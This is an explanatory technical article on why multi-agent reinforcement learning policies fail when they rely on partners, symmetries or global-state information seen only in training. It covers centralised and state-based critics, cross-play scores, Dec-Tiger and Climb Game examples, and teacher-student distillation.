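# Why multi-agent reinforcement learning policies fail when they assume knowledge of other agents or of the global state

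## What do multi-agent policies take for granted?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent has a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from its experience so far, and training adjusts the policies to earn more of a numerical reward. Training normally happens in a simulator, where the agents practise with copies of themselves or with the same few partners, and the software can feed the learning process facts that no agent could observe for itself. In deployment, the agents lose the familiar partners and the extra facts, and policies that scored well in the simulator sometimes fail badly.

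*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which two robots approach each other, say in a corridor, and must avoid a collision. Each can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. They pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left, so a pair that trains together settles on one side at random and then avoids collisions. When robots from two separate training runs meet, half the time one has learned left and the other right, and they crash, even though the corridor is the same and each robot does exactly what succeeded in training.

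### The team and what each member sees

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At every step the world is in some global state, a complete description of the environment at that moment, which no single agent normally sees. Each agent receives an observation of its own and picks an action at the same time as the others. The team then earns one shared reward, and the world moves to a new state. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes this as a tuple

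$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, \mathcal{H}, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $I$ is the set of $n$ agents, $S$ is the set of global states, and $A_i$ and $O_i$ are the sets of possible actions and observations for agent $i$. $T$ gives the probability that a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the shared reward, and $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations. The horizon $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the robots, the global state would include both robots' positions, speeds and steering angles, while each robot's observation is what its own camera picks up.

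All an agent can act on is its local history, the sequence of its own observations and actions up to now. The history begins with the first observation, and each step adds the agent's latest action and what it observes next:

$$h_{i,0} = (o_{i,0}), \qquad h_{i,t} = (h_{i,t-1}, a_{i,t-1}, o_{i,t}) \ \text{ for } t \geq 1$$

A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after each local history. The policies of the whole team form a joint policy, and its quality is the expected discounted return:

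$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

The product in the first formula is a severe restriction because it rules out any behaviour in which one agent's choice depends on something that only another agent saw. Suppose two agents each receive one of two observations and then choose once between two actions. A central controller that reads both observations faces four situations with four joint actions in each, which gives $4^4 = 256$ deterministic rules. Two separate agents have four rules each, which makes 16 combinations. The other 240 rules require at least one agent to know what the other observed. As Amato points out, most centralised policies therefore have no decentralised equivalent. If every agent saw the global state, each could run its own part of the central rule, and the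 restriction would disappear. The fully observable version can be solved exactly in time polynomial in the size of the problem, whereas solving a Dec-POMDP exactly takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the local policy as $\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$, with the current observation in place of the history. This difference in notation can mislead, because it describes an agent without memory, which can do arbitrarily worse than one that remembers.

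### Actors, critics and the bargain behind centralised training

Many of the methods at issue train two kinds of function. The actor is the policy itself, with adjustable parameters $\psi_i$. The critic estimates the expected return and serves only to train the actor. In the basic scheme that Amato sets out, the actor of agent $i$ moves along the gradient

$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, Q^\pi(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \, \nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \,\big]$$

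The right-hand factor gives the direction of parameter change that makes the action just taken more likely. The left-hand factor, $Q^\pi(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, is the expected return after joint history $\mathbf{h}$ and joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and it scales that change. The critic estimates $Q^\pi$ and improves its estimate by comparing each prediction with the reward received plus its own prediction for the next step.

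The actor receives only $h_i$, while the critic receives the whole team's histories, which no agent will have once deployed. The critic can use them because developers discard it after training. Information available only during training is called privileged information, and the practice of using it is called centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). Training can use the global state $s$, all the histories $\mathbf{h}$ and all the policies $\pi$, but each finished policy must run on $h_i$. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE, and he applies the term to any method that learns with information or coordination that is absent during execution. Besides methods with centralised critics, CTDE includes a large family of methods that learn a joint value for the team and split it into local values that each agent can maximise by itself.

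There are good reasons to use a centralized critic during training. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) grant in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that it lets agents work out beforehand how they will coordinate later, and that the values of states are usually easier to learn than the values of long histories. Because all the agents change as they learn, a critic that follows only one agent's history goes out of date, whereas a critic with access to all the agents can keep up more easily. In tests that Amato cites, MAPPO, a popular method with a central critic, did best when its designers hand-picked the privileged features relevant to the task. The critic is used only in training, so it adds no computation at deployment.

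Privileged information during training often makes learning faster, and sometimes makes it feasible at all, but no theorem guarantees this. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for history-based critics, a centralised critic and a decentralised one give the actor the same gradient on average, so any advantage of the centralised critic must come from its being easier to learn. In their experiments on common benchmarks, most tasks showed no significant difference between the two types. Privileged information cannot be used where there is no simulator or other central training phase.

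### Scoring a policy with its partner and with a stranger

The robots' trouble shows up only when someone exchanges the partners. The standard measurement does just that. Train the same method several times from different random seeds, and write $\pi^{(k)} = (\pi^{(k)}_1, \pi^{(k)}_2)$ for the pair that comes out of run $k$. The self-play score SP is the average return of pairs that trained together, and the cross-play score XP is the average return of pairs drawn from different runs:

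$$\mathrm{SP} = \mathbb{E}_k\big[J(\pi^{(k)}_1, \pi^{(k)}_2)\big], \qquad \mathrm{XP} = \mathbb{E}_{k \neq l}\big[J(\pi^{(k)}_1, \pi^{(l)}_2)\big]$$

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used this as a cheap stand-in for tests with human players. Laid out as a grid, with one run per row and per column, SP is the mean of the diagonal and XP the mean of everything else. Both scores describe a training method rather than any one policy. The relative gap is the share of the self-play score that disappears when the partner is a stranger:

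$$\frac{\mathrm{SP} - \mathrm{XP}}{\mathrm{SP}}$$

The robots score 1 point for passing and 0 for a crash. Pairs that trained together always pass, so SP = 1. Robots that trained separately match half the time, so XP = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½. The relative gap is (1 − ½)/1 = ½, meaning half of the apparent skill depended on the partner. These are expected values, and a few runs can give different results. If two of four runs learned left and two learned right, only 4 of the 12 off-diagonal cells hold a matching pair, and the measured XP is one third. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, likewise found that cross-play scores tend to fall into separate clusters, so too few runs can miss some of them.

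The relative gap depends on where the scale has its zero. If a crash loses 1 point instead of earning none, the same robots have XP = 0 and a relative gap of 1. Wolski and colleagues use the plain difference SP − XP, which avoids this problem but is harder to compare between games with different scales. A small gap also doesn't prove that the players are competent. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) includes a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. Without any way to signal, pairs that each settle on a card at random during training would have SP = 1, XP = 1/5 and a relative gap of 0.8. Players who pick at random every time would score 1/5 with anybody, so their gap would be zero. Wolski and colleagues guard against this by discarding implementations that do poorly even in self-play, which removed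 11 of their 22.

The gap between how well agents perform with their training partners and with unfamiliar ones is not always large. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five training runs did about as well with unfamiliar drivers as with their training partners. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler and colleagues (2025) found almost no gap in two layouts of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and a significant one in the remaining layouts. They attributed most of it to situations the agents had rarely encountered in training, rather than to incompatible policies, so a gap can have more than one cause.

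### Three assumptions

A policy may assume access to all or part of the global state. For example, a robot might learn to manoeuvre in a corridor using an overhead camera that shows another robot's steering angle, but is then deployed with only its front camera. The assumption can also enter through the critic, if it evaluates the robot's actions as if every robot could see the whole corridor.

It may also be shared knowledge of the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling $\phi$ of states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. In a corridor that looks the same on both sides, swapping left and right is a symmetry. Apply it to both robots of a pair that always swerves right and they always swerve left, with the same perfect score. Apply it to only one of them and they collide:

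$$J(\phi(\pi_1), \phi(\pi_2)) = J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = 1, \qquad J(\phi(\pi_1), \pi_2) = 0$$

The rules of the game don't favour either side, but two robots that trained together have settled on one, and each relies on the other having made the same choice. Methods designed to prevent this can also depend on an assumption. Benintendi and colleagues note that other-play, which trains an agent with randomly relabelled versions of its partner, needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance.

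The broadest assumption is that the other agents will behave as they did in training. To each agent, the others are part of the environment, and training raises $J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for the policies $\pi_{-i}$ that they followed at the time. It gives no guarantee about $J(\pi_i, \pi'_{-i})$ for any other policies $\pi'_{-i}$. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) described this as overfitting to the other agents. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of four in a purpose-built prediction game. The teams scored between about 9 and 10, but only between 4 and 5 after two members were replaced by agents with fixed policies. The same problem arises with opponents in competitive games, although the Dec-POMDP no longer fits there because each agent has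 its own reward.

### Three routes to failure

These assumptions cause failures in different ways, one of which is a missing input. If a policy learned to use the steering angle from the overhead camera, it has to act on a blank or a guess when the camera is gone. This can happen when developers let the actor read privileged information, or when they train a central controller and try to divide it up afterwards. An actor restricted to its local history from the start cannot fail this way.

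A policy can also fail when the other agents change. The robot still has every input it had in training, and its policy still suits its training partner very well, but it now meets a different robot. Such a change usually exposes reliance on a shared way of breaking symmetries, as it does in the corridor.

The remaining route to failure, and the easiest to overlook, is a misleading training signal from the critic. A policy can fail this way even when the actor uses only local information and is deployed with the partners it trained with. A critic that estimates return from the global state alone can bias the actor's gradient. In a corridor with a blind corner, for instance, it may assign no value to stopping to look, because looking changes what the robot knows but not the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, calls central information in the critic valid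 as long as the policies do not rely on it. That holds for the critic the overview describes, which also takes the agent's history as input. It does not hold for every critic, because a critic shapes the policy during training even though it is gone by deployment.

Generalisation failure, in the narrow sense, means that a policy does well under its training conditions and badly under new ones. A policy spoiled by its training signal does worse than it should even in the environment where it learned, with the same partners and observations. This may not be obvious from the training curve, which may just level off at a lower return than an agent with local information could have reached. Without a better policy for comparison, the low return can look like a sign that the task is hard.

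## What goes wrong when the critic sees the global state and the agents do not?

An actor learns only from its critic's scores, and many popular methods compute those scores from the global state alone because the true state is available in the simulator. MADDPG (2017) and COMA (2018), two early methods with centralised critics, made this common. Amato calls such critics unsound when agents see only part of the world. Lyu and colleagues prove that these critics can bias the actor's gradient even after learning the value of every state exactly.

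### Three critics, one formula

The critics at issue differ in what they take as input. A history critic estimates the return from the agents' joint history, a state-based critic from the global state, and a history-state critic from both. Each supplies the score in the same gradient formula for agent $i$:

$$g_{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^\pi(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\,\nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\big]$$

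$$g_{s} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^\pi(s, \mathbf{a})\,\nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\big]$$

$$g_{\mathbf{h},s} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^\pi(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\,\nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\big]$$

The expectation is over the histories, states and joint actions that occur under the team's current policies. In all three cases, the actor receives only its local history $h_i$.

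The history-state value satisfies a recursion in which the team's next action depends on its updated history $\mathbf{h}'$:

$$Q^\pi(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}) = R(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s', \mathbf{o} \mid s, \mathbf{a}}\Big[\sum_{\mathbf{a}'} \pi(\mathbf{a}' \mid \mathbf{h}')\, Q^\pi(\mathbf{h}', s', \mathbf{a}')\Big]$$

A state-based critic has no history to put into $\pi$. It would need the probability of each action given the state, but a team that acts on histories has no fixed probability of this kind. It may look around on its first two visits to a state and act on its third. Lyu and colleagues fill the gap with $\rho(\mathbf{a} \mid s)$, the share of the team's visits to state $s$ on which it takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$, with later visits discounted:

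$$Q^\pi(s, \mathbf{a}) = R(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}}\Big[\sum_{\mathbf{a}'} \rho(\mathbf{a}' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s', \mathbf{a}')\Big]$$

This makes the state value well defined, at the price of averaging over everything the agents might have observed on their way to $s$.

### Why state values cannot recover history values

After a joint history $\mathbf{h}$, the world is in state $s$ with probability $\Pr(s \mid \mathbf{h})$. Averaging over those states rewrites the state-based gradient as

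$$g_s = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[Q^\pi(s, \mathbf{a})\big]\,\nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\Big]$$

This would equal $g_{\mathbf{h}}$ if the average state value always matched the history value. Lyu and colleagues show that it need not, with an argument they adapt from Baisero and Amato's earlier work on single agents. Take two joint histories $\mathbf{h}_A$ and $\mathbf{h}_B$ that imply the same distribution over states, and one joint action $\mathbf{a}$. Because the histories differ, the agents may behave differently afterwards, and so earn different returns. The average state values, however, depend on the history only through the distribution over states, which is the same for both. If average state values always equalled history values, it would follow that

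$$Q^\pi(\mathbf{h}_A, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}_A}\big[Q^\pi(s, \mathbf{a})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}_B}\big[Q^\pi(s, \mathbf{a})\big] = Q^\pi(\mathbf{h}_B, \mathbf{a})$$

which contradicts the different returns.

Wrong values don't necessarily make the gradient wrong, since their errors could cancel in the average. Lyu and colleagues rule out this cancellation by using a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every pair of local history and action. Each component of the gradient then depends on the value of a single pair, so errors in different pairs cannot offset each other, and the argument from two histories applies to local histories as well. With the state-based critic, the actor loses the usual guarantee of converging to a local optimum. The COMA paper claimed this guarantee, but according to Lyu and colleagues its argument holds only if the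 agents observe everything.

The bias most affects actions that gather information. The robot that stops to look at a blind corner can choose better afterwards, but a critic that works from the state alone assigns a state the same value whether or not the robot has looked. Its estimates therefore include the delay from stopping but not the benefit of what the robot learns.

### Two agents, two doors and a tiger

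Dec-Tiger, a small standard test problem, shows this in numbers. Two agents stand in front of two doors, and a tiger is equally likely to be behind either one. At every step, each agent either listens or opens a door. When both listen, the team loses 2 points, and each agent separately hears the tiger on the left or on the right, correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door ends the episode. The team's reward is 20 if both agents open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, and −100 if they open different doors. If only one agent opens a door, the reward is 9 for the safe door and −101 for the tiger's.

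Lyu and colleagues consider a team that listens twice. Each agent then opens the door opposite the side where it heard the tiger more often, or picks at random if it heard each side once. An agent is right twice with probability 0.7225 and hears one report of each kind with probability 0.255, so it finds the safe door with probability 0.7225 + ½ · 0.255 = 0.85. The expected reward at the doors is

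$$0.85^2 \cdot 20 + 0.15^2 \cdot (-50) + 2 \cdot 0.85 \cdot 0.15 \cdot (-100) = -12.175$$

Two rounds of listening bring the undiscounted total to −16.175. This is the history value of listening at the start, and it matches the printed figure. The plan is poor, since two agents who always opened the left door immediately would average −15.

The game also contains histories of the kind the proof needs. Suppose agent 1 has heard "left" twice and agent 2 has heard "right" twice. The evidence cancels out, so the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The same is true if each agent has heard "left" once and "right" once. If both agents listen once more in the first case, the third report cannot change either agent's majority, so they will open different doors, and the listen is worth −2 − 100 = −102. In the second case, the third report breaks both ties, each agent finds the safe door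 with probability 0.85, and the listen is worth −2 − 12.175 = −14.175. A state-based critic has to give both listens the same value.

Lyu and colleagues put that value at −18.175. It follows from their recursion. The team listens on two thirds of its visits to a state and opens doors on the remaining third, and listening leaves the tiger where it was. Writing $V(s)$ for the average value of the state, this gives

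$$V(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(-2 + V(s)\big) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-12.175) = -16.175$$

$$Q(s, \text{listen}) = -2 + V(s) = -18.175$$

The recursion in effect describes a team that forgets how often it has listened. Once it has started listening, this team listens three times on average, while the real team listens twice. The paper also defines the state value as an average of history-state values over the histories that lead to the state. This formula yields −8.77 because it includes a third round of listening that the real team never carries out but that would have helped. The two definitions therefore disagree, though under both, a state has the same value whatever the history.

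Two other printed figures also change on recalculation.

| Quantity | Printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| History value of both listening at the start | −16.175 | −16.175 |
| State value of both listening, by the recursion | −18.175 | −18.175 |
| State value of both listening, by averaging over histories | −18.175 | −8.77 |
| History value of both listening again after each heard "left" twice | 19.93 | 17.93 |
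| Average state value when an agent that heard "left" twice opens the right door | 4.465 | −0.854 |

The figure of 19.93 omits the penalty for the extra listen. The error in the 4.465 figure matters more because the paper uses it as an example of a biased gradient. The corrected figure of −0.854 equals the history value, so this example shows no bias. This is expected, because opening a door ends the episode and leaves no later behaviour for the history to affect. The general proof doesn't depend on this example.

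The actor usually learns from the critic's one-step error, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which is positive when a step went better than expected. When both agents listen, the reward is −2 and the state doesn't change, so without discounting $\delta$ is always −2, whatever the agents have heard. With a history critic, the error is $-2 + V(\mathbf{h}') - V(\mathbf{h})$, which is positive when the new reports raise the critic's estimate of the team's return by more than 2 points.

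This can reverse the choice the actor learns. Suppose the team now listens three times before opening. Each agent finds the safe door with probability 0.939, and the average return rises from −16.175 to about 0.05. Consider an agent that has heard "left" twice and is due to listen again. Its expected return from that point is 7.40 if it listens as planned and 5.68 if it opens the right-hand door now, while its partner is still listening. Listening is better, mainly because the partner will probably open the same door at the next step. The state-based critic correctly values opening at 5.68 but values listening at $V(s) - 2$, or −1.95, so the update pushes the agent to open too early. The averaging formula gives 2.55 for listening, which still ranks it below opening.

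Amato predicts that a team trained with a state-based critic would open a door blindly. The critic's values alone do not guarantee this. For the team that listens three times, the critic still assigns −1.95 to a first listen and −15 to blindly opening an agreed door. It can therefore favour some listening, but too little.

### Why a history critic does not cure miscoordination

A centralised history critic avoids this bias, and it also has information about every agent. It would be natural to expect that it helps the agents coordinate. The equality of expected gradients between centralised and decentralised history critics rules that out, at least once the critics have learned their values. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first proved it for histories cut to a fixed length, and the 2024 paper extends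 it to full histories. The proof rests on one identity:

$$Q_i^\pi(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a} \mid h_i, a_i}\big[\,Q^\pi(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\,\big]$$

The left side is the value that a decentralised critic learns for agent $i$. The right side is the centralised value, averaged over everything the other agents might have seen and done. A decentralised critic does this averaging while it learns. With a centralised critic, the averaging happens in the actor's update instead, because the actor's choice cannot depend on its partner's history or action.

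The Climb Game makes the consequence easy to check. Two agents each choose one of three actions, once, and receive a shared reward:

| | Agent 1: $u_1$ | Agent 1: $u_2$ | Agent 1: $u_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: $u_1$** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: $u_2$** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: $u_3$** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both play $u_1$. If agent 2 starts by choosing at random, agent 1's actions have average values of

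$$u_1: \tfrac{11 - 30 + 0}{3} = -\tfrac{19}{3}, \qquad u_2: \tfrac{-30 + 7 + 0}{3} = -\tfrac{23}{3}, \qquad u_3: \tfrac{0 + 6 + 5}{3} = \tfrac{11}{3}$$

Agent 2's values are −19/3, −17/3 and 5/3. Both agents therefore shift towards $u_3$, and each agent's shift makes $u_1$ even less attractive to the other. If agent 2 splits its remaining choices evenly between $u_2$ and $u_3$, agent 1 prefers $u_1$ only when agent 2 plays it at least about 65% of the time.

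A centralised critic learns that the joint action $(u_1, u_1)$ is worth 11. But when agent 1 tries $u_1$, agent 2 rarely plays it at the same time, and the updates average out to the same −19/3. Lyu and colleagues ran each method 50 times, and with either kind of critic, the agents settled on $(u_3, u_3)$, worth 5. A central controller that picked both actions reached 11 because it could reinforce them together.

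### More information, noisier updates

Even when centralised and decentralised critics give the same gradient on average, their gradients can vary by different amounts from sample to sample. When agent 1 tries $u_1$ against a random partner, a decentralised critic scores it −19/3 every time. A centralised critic scores it 11, −30 or 0, depending on what the partner did. These scores also average −19/3, but their standard deviation is about 17, so agent 1 needs many more samples to estimate the mean.

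Lyu and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let $\hat g_i$ be the gradient estimate from one sample with a decentralised critic, $\hat g_{\mathbf{h}}$ the estimate with a centralised history critic and $\hat g_{\mathbf{h},s}$ the estimate with a history-state critic. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_i] \;\leq\; \mathrm{Var}[\hat g_{\mathbf{h}}] \;\leq\; \mathrm{Var}[\hat g_{\mathbf{h},s}]$$

Each input that the actor lacks can change the critic's score while what the actor observes stays the same. A state-based critic also adds variance. In the special cases where its values are unbiased, its gradient has at least as much variance as the centralised history critic's, so it can never improve on the history critic in both bias and variance.

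These theorems assume that each critic has learned its values exactly. In practice critics are still learning, and the values that are best for the actor tend to be the hardest to learn. A decentralised critic has to adapt as other agents' policies change, and any history critic has to learn which parts of a long history matter, often from sparse rewards. A state-based critic avoids both problems and often learns fastest. The error in a half-trained history critic can easily outweigh the theoretical bias of a well-trained state-based one, so the choice between them depends on the task.

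### What happened on the benchmarks

The experiments reflect this trade-off. Lyu and colleagues usually ran each method 20 times per task. Centralised and decentralised history critics performed differently on only a few tasks, and the decentralised critic did better on most of those. In some navigation tasks, where agents have to reach their targets without colliding, the decentralised runs reliably found the solution while some of the centralised runs struggled. In Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, enlarging the grid from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12 hurt the centralised critic noticeably more than the decentralised one.

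Dec-Tiger was another exception. With the centralised history critic, the agents learned not to listen at all and to open an agreed door at the first step, while those with decentralised critics did better. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the variance, because partners whose policies keep shifting rarely open the right door together, so the agents never learn that listening helps. Amato predicts the same behaviour for a state-based critic, but the history critic does not have that critic's bias, so a team's failure to gather information does not prove that its critic was state-based.

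The state-based critic did well on several tasks. Lyu and colleagues trained COMA with different critics in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), where each agent commands one unit in a battle, and the state-based critic performed best in most scenarios. They attribute this to how little relevant information is hidden from each unit. A unit sees everything within a certain radius, without noise, and units further away rarely affect what it should do next. Its latest observation is so nearly as useful as its whole history, and different histories that lead to the same state have nearly the same value. Lyu and colleagues give the same reason for MADDPG's success in its original test environments.

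A task can hide a lot from the agents and still have this property. In one benchmark, two agents try to meet on a grid without seeing each other. They can walk to an agreed spot and wait there, which requires no memory. Lyu and colleagues add that even a policy without memory does not generally remove the bias, because the same state can produce different observations, which can lead to different behaviour. The bias is small when the agents see almost everything that matters. A good SMAC score is therefore weak evidence that a state-based critic will work in a task where agents have to search, listen or remember.

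The state-based critic's errors may have helped in one task, Move Box, where two agents have to push a heavy box together and earn 100 for reaching a distant target or 10 for a near one. Teams trained with either kind of history critic went to the near target, for much the same reason as in the Climb Game, while the team trained with the state-based critic reached the distant one. Lyu and colleagues suggest that bias and variance can sometimes move a team out of a poor solution. The theory does not imply that the bias will help, though, and in a recycling task where agents had to cooperate to collect large items, they did not learn to do so under any of the critics.

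### Giving the critic both

The simplest remedy is to keep the state and add the history. A history-state critic is unbiased because its values average out to the history values:

$$Q^\pi(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[\,Q^\pi(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\,\big]$$

Suppose that both agents in the Dec-Tiger team that listens twice have heard "left" both times. One more listen is worth 18 if the tiger is on the left and −52 if it is on the right, since both agents will open the right door whatever they hear next. The four reports make the left 99.9% likely, and weighting the two values by their probabilities gives 17.93, which equals the history value. The critic can use the tiger's true position because it also takes into account what the agents know, and therefore what they will do.

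Lyu and colleagues built this critic by adding the state to the history and changing nothing else. It performed about as well as the others in most environments and usually better in the more complicated or less observable ones. In Predator and Prey, where agents chase a moving target, it had a clear advantage, especially late in training. Lyu and colleagues recommend it as the default for an unfamiliar task, even though its gradient has the highest variance in theory. Amato agrees that it often performs best but notes that nobody knows exactly why it is easier to learn than a critic that uses only the history. Where no simulator can supply the state, Lyu and colleagues advise using decentralised critics.

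A method's name doesn't always indicate which critic it uses. Lyu and colleagues list MAPPO among the methods that estimate value from both history and state, while Amato describes the original version as using state-based critics and policies that react to a single observation. Anyone using an existing implementation has to check which inputs its critic receives.

### The state in value factorisation

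Value factorisation methods also use the global state in training, but in a way that avoids the bias. These methods have no separate actor. Each agent learns a local value function $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ and picks the action with the highest value. During training, a mixing function combines the local values into a joint value for the whole team, which the method fits to the shared reward. In QMIX, one of the best-known methods of this kind, the state determines the weights of the mix:

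$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}) = f_s\big(Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, Q_n(h_n, a_n)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0$$

The condition on the right means that raising an agent's local value never lowers the joint value. So if every agent picks its own best action, the team picks the best joint action without any agent needing to know the state.

Amato credits Marchesini and colleagues (2024) with showing that using the state in the joint value introduces no bias. The joint value still depends on the agents' histories through their local values, and the state only adds information, much as in a history-state critic. Each agent also chooses its actions from $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ alone. In Dec-Tiger, repeatedly hearing "left" can still raise an agent's local value for opening the right door.

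The state can still limit what such a method can learn. QPLEX, a later method, has a more flexible mix that can in principle represent every joint value function in which the agents' individual best actions form the best joint action. To do so, it needs mixing weights that depend on the joint history. As Amato points out, the implementation computes them from the state alone, so two histories that lead to the same state get the same weights even if they need different ones. Under partial observability, QPLEX can therefore no longer represent all of these functions. The shorter input may still be worth this loss in practice, and Amato considers it an open question which extra information to use and how.

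## What goes wrong when a policy learns to use information it will not have?

Unlike a critic, which is used only in the simulator, a policy has to run in deployment. Developers still often start with a policy that acts on the global state, because learning to act well is much easier when nothing is hidden. They then have to replace it with a policy that acts on local histories, and this replacement can reduce performance by more than the missing information alone would.

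### Copying a teacher that sees the state

Developers usually make the replacement through teacher-student distillation. They first train a teacher, a policy $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ that reads the state from the simulator. They then train a student, $\pi(a \mid h)$, to imitate the teacher from the history alone. In DAgger, a popular imitation algorithm, the student acts in the simulator, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reaches. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) describes the appeal as separating the problem of seeing from the problem of acting. In controlled experiments that the paper cites, distillation was faster and more stable than reinforcement learning without the state. Distillation has also worked well for walking robots and autonomous driving.

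A one-step example shows how it can fail. Two states are equally likely, and the student's observation is the same in both.

| Action | Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The teacher plays A in state 1 and B in state 2, and always earns 1. A student trained with the standard logarithmic loss learns the teacher's average behaviour,

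$$\hat\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid h)\, \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

so it plays A half the time and B half the time, whatever the state, and earns 0.5. The best policy without the state always plays C and earns 0.8. Of the 0.5 points that separate student from teacher, 0.2 are the unavoidable price of not seeing the state, and copying causes the other 0.3. The teacher never plays C, because it always has something better to do, so nothing in its demonstrations points the student towards C.

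More data would not help. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, prove this in their Proposition 3.1, using an even simpler problem with no safe action. The first of two observations always appears in state 1 and appears with probability $1-\kappa$ in state 2, while the second appears only in state 2. The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, measures how informative the observations are. Cai and colleagues choose the starting probabilities so that both states are equally likely after the first observation. Action 1 pays 1 in state 1, action 2 pays a smaller amount $\epsilon$ in state 2, and anything else pays nothing. After the first observation, the best choice is action 1, worth ½, but the distilled student picks each action half the time and earns only $(1+\epsilon)/4$. Over both observations, this gives

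$$J(\hat\pi) \leq \max_\pi J(\pi) - \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\kappa)}{4}$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the student earns about 0.22 and the best policy about 0.37. The student can learn from the demonstrations which action is best in each state, but not that one action is worth ten times as much as the other. The result holds however the training data were collected and for the common measures of mismatch between teacher and student, but the proof needs a measure with a single best match. Under total variation distance, for instance, every mix of the two actions fits the teacher equally well, so the student could end up with any of them.

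### When the history gives the state away

Distillation works if the student can reconstruct what the teacher sees. Cai and colleagues call their version of this requirement the deterministic filter condition. Every history that can occur must leave exactly one possible state, so that for some function $\phi_t$,

$$\Pr\big(s_t = \phi_t(h_t) \mid h_t\big) = 1$$

Nobody needs to know $\phi_t$ in advance. The condition holds if each observation can come from only one state. It also holds if the starting state is fixed and the dynamics are deterministic, even when the observations are useless, because a robot can then track its position from its own moves. More generally, it holds if the most recent observations and actions determine the state, however many of them are needed. The example with actions A, B and C violates the condition because both states remain possible.

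Under this condition, the student needs only a table for updating its knowledge of the state. The algorithm fills this table while the teacher runs in the simulator, recording each previous state, action, new observation and new state. In deployment, the student uses the table to work out the current state from the previous state, its last action and the new observation, and then takes the teacher's action. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the probability of encountering a missing or wrong entry during an episode is at most $\epsilon$, the student's return is at most $\mathcal{H}\epsilon$ below the teacher's. The data and computing time grow polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas without access to the state, the number of episodes can grow exponentially with the number of observations needed to identify it. When Cai and colleagues tested distillation on small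 random problems that satisfied the condition, it had the highest average return in all eight settings, although its lead was mostly smaller than the reported spread.

Real observations are usually less clear-cut. Song and colleagues tried to predict the state of simulated walking robots from images, and errors persisted, especially early in an episode. They measure the remaining uncertainty by the decodability error,

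$$\varepsilon_t = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \max_s \Pr(s \mid h_t)\big]$$

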